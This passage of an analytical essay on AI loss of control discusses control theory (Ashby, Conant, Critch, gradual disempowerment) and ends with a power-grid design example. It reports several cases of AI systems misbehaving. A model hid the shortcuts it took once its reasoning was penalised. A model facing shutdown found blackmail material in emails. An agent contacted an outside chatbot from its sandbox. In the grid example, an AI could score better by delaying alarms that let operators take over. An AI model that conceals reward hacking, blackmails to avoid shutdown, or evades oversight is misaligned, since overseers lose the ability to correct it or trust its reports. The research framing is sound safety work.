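| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcut-taking grew by about a quarter, and silent shortcuts, which a count of suspicious words would miss, roughly quadrupled. Such a count would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk. One small run can't establish how large the effect would be in other models.

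The penalty made the training algorithm reduce whatever the penalty could detect, including the words. A shortcut with no comment earned the same reward as one with a comment and avoided the penalty, so training favoured it, as selection favoured the learners that cooperated. This can explain the figures without assuming that the model learned to hide its cheating or knew that anyone was reading.

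A more capable model might know, and might leave out the words for that reason. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. To distinguish a habit from a strategy, researchers could use the idea behind Kenton and colleagues' test and change the consequences of the words, by convincing the model that nobody will read or penalise its reasoning. If it then starts mentioning its shortcuts again, its silence depended on the consequences, and calling it an agent would help predict when it will be silent. If nothing changes, the silence is probably a habit left over from training, although a model that didn't believe the researchers would also stay silent.

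## What agency adds to a control failure

When a model's written reasoning omits shortcuts it used, overseers lose the same information whether the omission is habitual or strategic, but a strategic omission may be harder to correct. The table compares failures with and without an agent on four points.

| | No agent in the loop | An agent in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure adapt to correction? | It responds to corrections by a fixed rule | It may change its method |
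| How far does it spread? | Along existing connections, and to every copy of a faulty design | Also along connections that the agent makes |
| How fast does it develop? | In seconds or years, depending on the process | Over the same range, but the agent may choose when to act |
| Does fixing the loop end it? | Usually, though damage and bad records remain | Perhaps only until the agent finds another route |

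A control loop with no agent in it can seem to resist its operators, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. But MCAS could only repeat one command. Once a crew cut power to the tail's motor, MCAS had no other way to move the tail and could not look for one. The model in Anthropic's shutdown test, by contrast, found material for blackmail in its supervisor's emails.

Failures can spread widely without an agent. The same design error caused crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia because both aircraft carried the same software. But an agent can also create a connection that nobody planned, as an OpenAI agent did when it questioned an outside chatbot from its sandbox.

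Speed is a poor way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The Chernobyl reactor surged out of control in seconds, while the simulated police patrols drifted over hundreds of days. An agent can fail just as quickly or slowly, although one that knows when inspections happen could wait until one is over before acting.

Repairs don't always work cleanly even without an agent. A police force that corrects its patrol rule still has years of lopsided records.

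### Faults that work against their repair

The best argument for treating agency as the decisive difference is that an agent, unlike a badly tuned control loop, has an instrumental reason to interfere with its repair and testing if the repair would frustrate its goal. An engineer who turns down a thermostat's gain doesn't have to worry that the thermostat will turn it back up, or work properly only when watched, so today's test is still good evidence next week.

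A failure is also harder to stop when there are more routes to it. Suppose engineers have a 90% chance of finding and closing any given route, independently of the others. They would stop a fault with only one route 90% of the time. If an agent could reach the same result by ten routes, the chance that they close all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

This argument applies only to agents that stand to lose something from the repair. An agent that shares the engineers' aims could report its own faults and suggest fixes, which a thermostat can't do. The argument also holds only if systems without a common goal don't resist repair, and competition may be a counterexample.

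### Competition that resists correction

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes failures that resist correction even though nobody involved intends them. His example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is "agent-agnostic" because who leads makes little difference. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

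In Critch's main story, companies automate their management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Competition leads to the same result in two other versions, one in which engineers are automated before managers and one in which banks and regulators try to keep up. In the second of these, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, then relax their own rules.

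A simple model shows why action against individual companies has little effect. Suppose automated companies start with 1% of an industry and grow by 30% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The ratio of automated to other business rises by a factor of 1.30/1.05 each year, so automated companies reach half the industry in about 21 years. If a regulator closes half of the automated companies at any point before then, they reach that share about three years later. A tax that cuts their growth to 5% would stop their share from rising.

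Critch also imagines two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. In one version, machines retaliate automatically when they detect an attack. In the other, people watch the detectors and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war. Moving the decision from machines to people makes no difference here, because the people have orders to do the same thing.

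*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI replaces most workers, companies will depend less on people as employees and customers, and governments will depend less on people's taxes.

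A remedy in one part of society can weaken human influence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, it protects their income, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues say that human influence could decline in this way even if every AI system followed its local instructions.

Their evidence includes "rentier states", which rely largely on oil revenue or other outside income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports part of the argument, but such states still need people as officials and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that theories of gradual disempowerment also assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep advancing without interruption.

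*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come after AI is deployed, in how society uses it and whether people can still meet their needs. Removing agency from one model would have little effect on either.

### Whether a competitive economy is an agent

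One reply is that these systems resist correction because they are agents, and that critics have drawn the boundary too narrowly. Critch offers an informal definition that would support this view. A process that runs on several agents could itself count as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. Under this definition, the group walking to the restaurant would be an agent.

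Kenton and colleagues' test gives the reply some support. If automation stopped being profitable, companies would stop automating, so the economy as a whole adapts to the effects of what it does.

If we accept this reply, we can still claim that only agents resist repair, but removing agency would involve something different. If every AI system in the economy were a plain predictor, managers and investors would still respond to profit, and the larger agent would still exist. Removing it would mean changing the rules of competition.

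Repairing the economy also differs from repairing a planning agent, because the economy has no single model of the future in which it could foresee a new tax and prevent it. Companies can foresee the tax and lobby against it, so the resistance still comes from agents, though they need not share a plan. Critch advises against calling these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He recommends looking for the control loops that sustain them, and he considers work on individual agents complementary to work on competitive pressure.

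### Losing control without an AI gaining it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of what people want to do. People have control if they can choose goals that are realistic but not certain to come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. Most definitions of losing control over AI instead describe a machine that escapes its overseers. On the paper's definition, nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, because the sun will rise anyway. Power over crops is not enough for control either, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

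Under their definition, whether control has been lost depends on which person or group is meant and which level of goal. For example, a shop owner may lose control of deliveries but keep the business going with another supplier. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. The table lists the four things that Chin and colleagues think control requires, with an invented example of how people could lose each one.

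| Requirement | How people could lose it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | A council uses a planning program for so long that nobody on its staff can draw up an alternative |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Fake reviews written by AI leave shoppers unable to tell which products are safe |
| Enough different responses for the disturbances that occur | A fraud detector blocks thousands of accounts at once, and the bank has ten people to handle appeals |
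| Parts whose goals fit together | One hospital program fills more beds while another cuts nursing shifts |

None of these programs resists anyone or gains power. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long faced such losses, and that AI far below superintelligence could cause more of them.

The definition's breadth is also a weakness. A storm that ruins a picnic counts as a small loss of control, so the definition alone doesn't identify which losses are dangerous. Distinguishing levels of goals helps, because losing the ability to feed a country is worse than losing the ability to eat outdoors. But the framework doesn't make a resisting agent easier to stop. It is mainly useful for finding failures that people would miss if they looked only for escaping machines.

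### Requisite variety

The third requirement in the table comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats regulation as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. In the version below, electricity demand can fall by 100 megawatts (MW), stay the same or rise by 100, and each entry is the surplus of supply over demand after the operator responds.

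| Disturbance | Cut output by 100 MW | Leave output alone | Raise output by 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand falls by 100 MW | 0 | +100 | +200 |
| Demand stays the same | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Demand rises by 100 MW | −200 | −100 | 0 |

An operator with all three responses can always reach zero. If the operator can't raise output, a rise in demand leaves a shortage of at least 100 MW, whichever of the other two responses they choose.

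Ashby's general result covers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. With *c* responses, the regulator can then produce any one outcome in at most *c* rows. If there are *r* disturbances, it needs at least *r*/*c* different outcomes to cover them all. Three disturbances and two responses give 3/2, so at least two outcomes are unavoidable. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, and *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for passive protection:

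*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*.

*V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, *E* is the outcomes, *D* the disturbances and *R* the responses. *K* is the variety that a buffer absorbs before the regulator has to act. Ashby's examples of the two kinds of defence are a tortoise, which relies on its shell, and a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and parry each attack. A designer who gives a machine fewer responses therefore needs a larger buffer, such as large batteries on a power grid, or has to accept worse outcomes.

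A capable regulator can also give people more control. If a thermostat holds the room at the temperature on its dial, the householder controls the temperature by turning the dial. A weaker thermostat gives the householder less control. The limit applies to overseers too. *Ashby Ch 11*, a condensed version of his chapter on the law, recounts his remark that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man. Similarly, one person who supervises thousands of automated decisions an hour can respond individually to very few of them.

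But the law concerns only the number of different responses available, however they are produced. A long table of fixed instructions could provide as many as a planner if its designers could list the disturbances in advance. Removing a machine's own goals need not weaken control, though removing its sensors or limiting its actions can.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby went further and argued that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, and they call this a model.

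The proof begins with a supposedly best regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. If one outcome occurs 60% of the time overall and the other 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Shifting some of the regulator's choices toward the more common outcome to make the split 70–30 lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator wasn't the best. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without changing the entropy.

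This proves much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call them unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that only copies its input would count as a model.

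Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because an operator who permanently disconnects every customer from the grid produces the same outcome every day. The entropy of that outcome is zero, and the constant policy would count as a model of the grid.

Wentworth proves that a regulator needs an internal model under four conditions: it makes the best possible decisions, receives its information in stages, stores as little of it as possible, and faces later tasks varied enough that any difference in its information could matter. Such a regulator has to keep exactly what its early information implies about the state of the system. A general assistant may face tasks this varied, unlike a household thermostat.

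Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the broad claim by weakening what it means to have a model. They count a machine as a good regulator if it has a starting state from which it keeps the system within an acceptable range forever. An observer can then always describe the machine as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates consistently. If the machine always does the same thing, the belief could be just that the surroundings are within the range, and it would never change. They accept that such a model is trivial. Like Dennett, they treat the model as part of an observer's interpretation, but one that depends on real patterns in the machine's behaviour.

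### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent receives a goal made of up to *n* steps and chooses actions to achieve it. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who can observe how it would act on enough different goals can work out how its environment responds to actions. If an action really leads to some result with probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

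√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 7 points for one that can handle goals of 101 steps.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. For example, one goal might require a switch to work at most 30 times in 100 tries, and the other more than 30. A competent agent picks the goal more likely to succeed. An observer can estimate how reliable the switch is by varying the threshold and seeing where the agent's choice changes. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model on average, even from agents that completely failed at some goals.

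A designer trying to lower a machine's agency can't keep it ignorant of how its environment works if it must handle long and varied tasks. Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of each action, since such an agent's choices need not contain any information about how likely those results are. Limiting an agent to immediate results could therefore remove its need for a world model, but the agent could no longer plan for later ones.

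Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomness, and to less general agents.

Under Carlsmith's conditions, an agent also needs a world model to resist control. But the theorem only shows that an agent models the environment in which it is competent. An agent that can reroute electricity around any fault must contain information about power lines, and it may contain none about its operators. The proof also assumes that the agent is given its goals, so it doesn't show that a system with a world model will develop goals of its own. Scientist AI depends on a system having a world model without developing such goals.

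### Systematic and incoherent errors

Whether resistance or ordinary malfunction is the greater danger depends partly on how AI systems fail in practice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same task many times and divide its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose one program always forecasts 30 MW too much demand, while another is 30 MW too high half the time and 30 MW too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 900, which is all bias for the first program and all variance for the second. Averaging nine independent forecasts from the second program would cut its typical error to 10 MW, but averaging wouldn't reduce the first program's error.

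Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the higher its error-incoherence. This held even among attempts at the same question, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

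Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a goal. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

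Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives limited support to the engineers who would concentrate on the loop. The study's tasks had clear right answers, and developers have since released much more capable models than the ones it tested. The researchers also warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. The agents that hid their cheating in the summer of 2026 may be examples of that.

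The division between bias and variance also doesn't match the one between agents and other systems. The thermostat on the other side of a wall from an oven isn't an agent, but its error is all bias because it's wrong in the same way every time someone cooks dinner. Systematic errors can also do most of the harm when they are a small share of failures. If 95 of 100 failures are incoherent and do 1 unit of harm each, and the other five are systematic and do 100 units each, those five do 84% of the harm.

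Hägele and colleagues expect that correcting errors along the way would reduce incoherence. A company can ask a model the same question ten times and combine the answers, but it usually can't repeat an action in the world, because the first attempt has already changed the situation.

### An AI that manages a power grid

Suppose a company wants AI to help run a regional power grid by forecasting demand, scheduling power stations and rerouting electricity when a line fails. An engineer who wants to remove agency would use a predictor. Ordinary code would list possible plans, the predictor would estimate the chance that each one causes an overload, and an operator would choose one. The engineer would limit the list to settings on the grid's own equipment, so it could never include a plan to change the software or persuade the operator. The predictor would keep no notes between questions, and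 nobody would choose between versions of it based on their effects on the grid.

An engineer who thinks control fails mainly in the control loop might let the AI act and learn. The engineer would first examine the delays in the grid's measurements and work through the STPA questions about unsafe actions. They would then limit how fast the AI may change any setting, install independent meters and add batteries to absorb sudden changes. They would also need a backup controller, because customers keep using electricity when the AI is switched off.

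| Decision | Engineer who removes agency | Engineer who repairs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A power station fails, with seconds to respond | Fixed automatic controls | The same controls, tested for gain and delay |
| A line overheats, with minutes to respond | The predictor ranks approved plans and an operator picks one | The AI acts at once, within limits on each setting |
| Tomorrow's schedule | The predictor compares schedules and an operator approves one | The AI writes the schedule and a separate program checks it |
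| Memory | None between questions | Kept, with a log that the AI can't edit |

They agree about the fastest decisions because a person is too slow to make them. Suppose a large power station fails and the grid's frequency falls from 50 cycles per second by 0.3 every second. If equipment starts disconnecting customers at 49, that leaves about three seconds to act. A simple controller can respond in that time without a world model or a plan.

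They disagree most about decisions that take minutes. Suppose a storm causes 20 warnings in ten minutes and an operator needs two minutes to judge each one. The company would need four operators on duty to do that 40 minutes of work in time. Stored plans would save time, but a grid with 20 lines has 20 possible single failures and 190 possible double failures. If the grid has 50 plans and the conditions of Ashby's law hold, those 210 failures must lead to at least five different outcomes, at most one of which can be the target. Real plans often suit several faults, so the shortage of plans may be smaller. The first engineer would have to make up for the shortage with more operators, spare lines or batteries.

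The second engineer has a different problem if the company trains the AI to minimise power cuts. If cuts are more common when operators take over, the AI could score better by delaying the alarms that prompt them to step in. Limits on power settings wouldn't prevent this. The engineer could send the alarms to operators directly from separate meters and give them a disconnect switch that the AI can't reach.

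The engineer could also check for the problem in a simulation, using Kenton and colleagues' idea of changing what actions do. The AI would train on some simulated grids where a takeover leads to more power cuts and others where it leads to fewer, and it would be able to tell which kind it is in. If it raises the alarm later on the grids where takeovers lower its score than on the others, its alarms depend on what the operators will do next, which more batteries or a faster meter would not fix.
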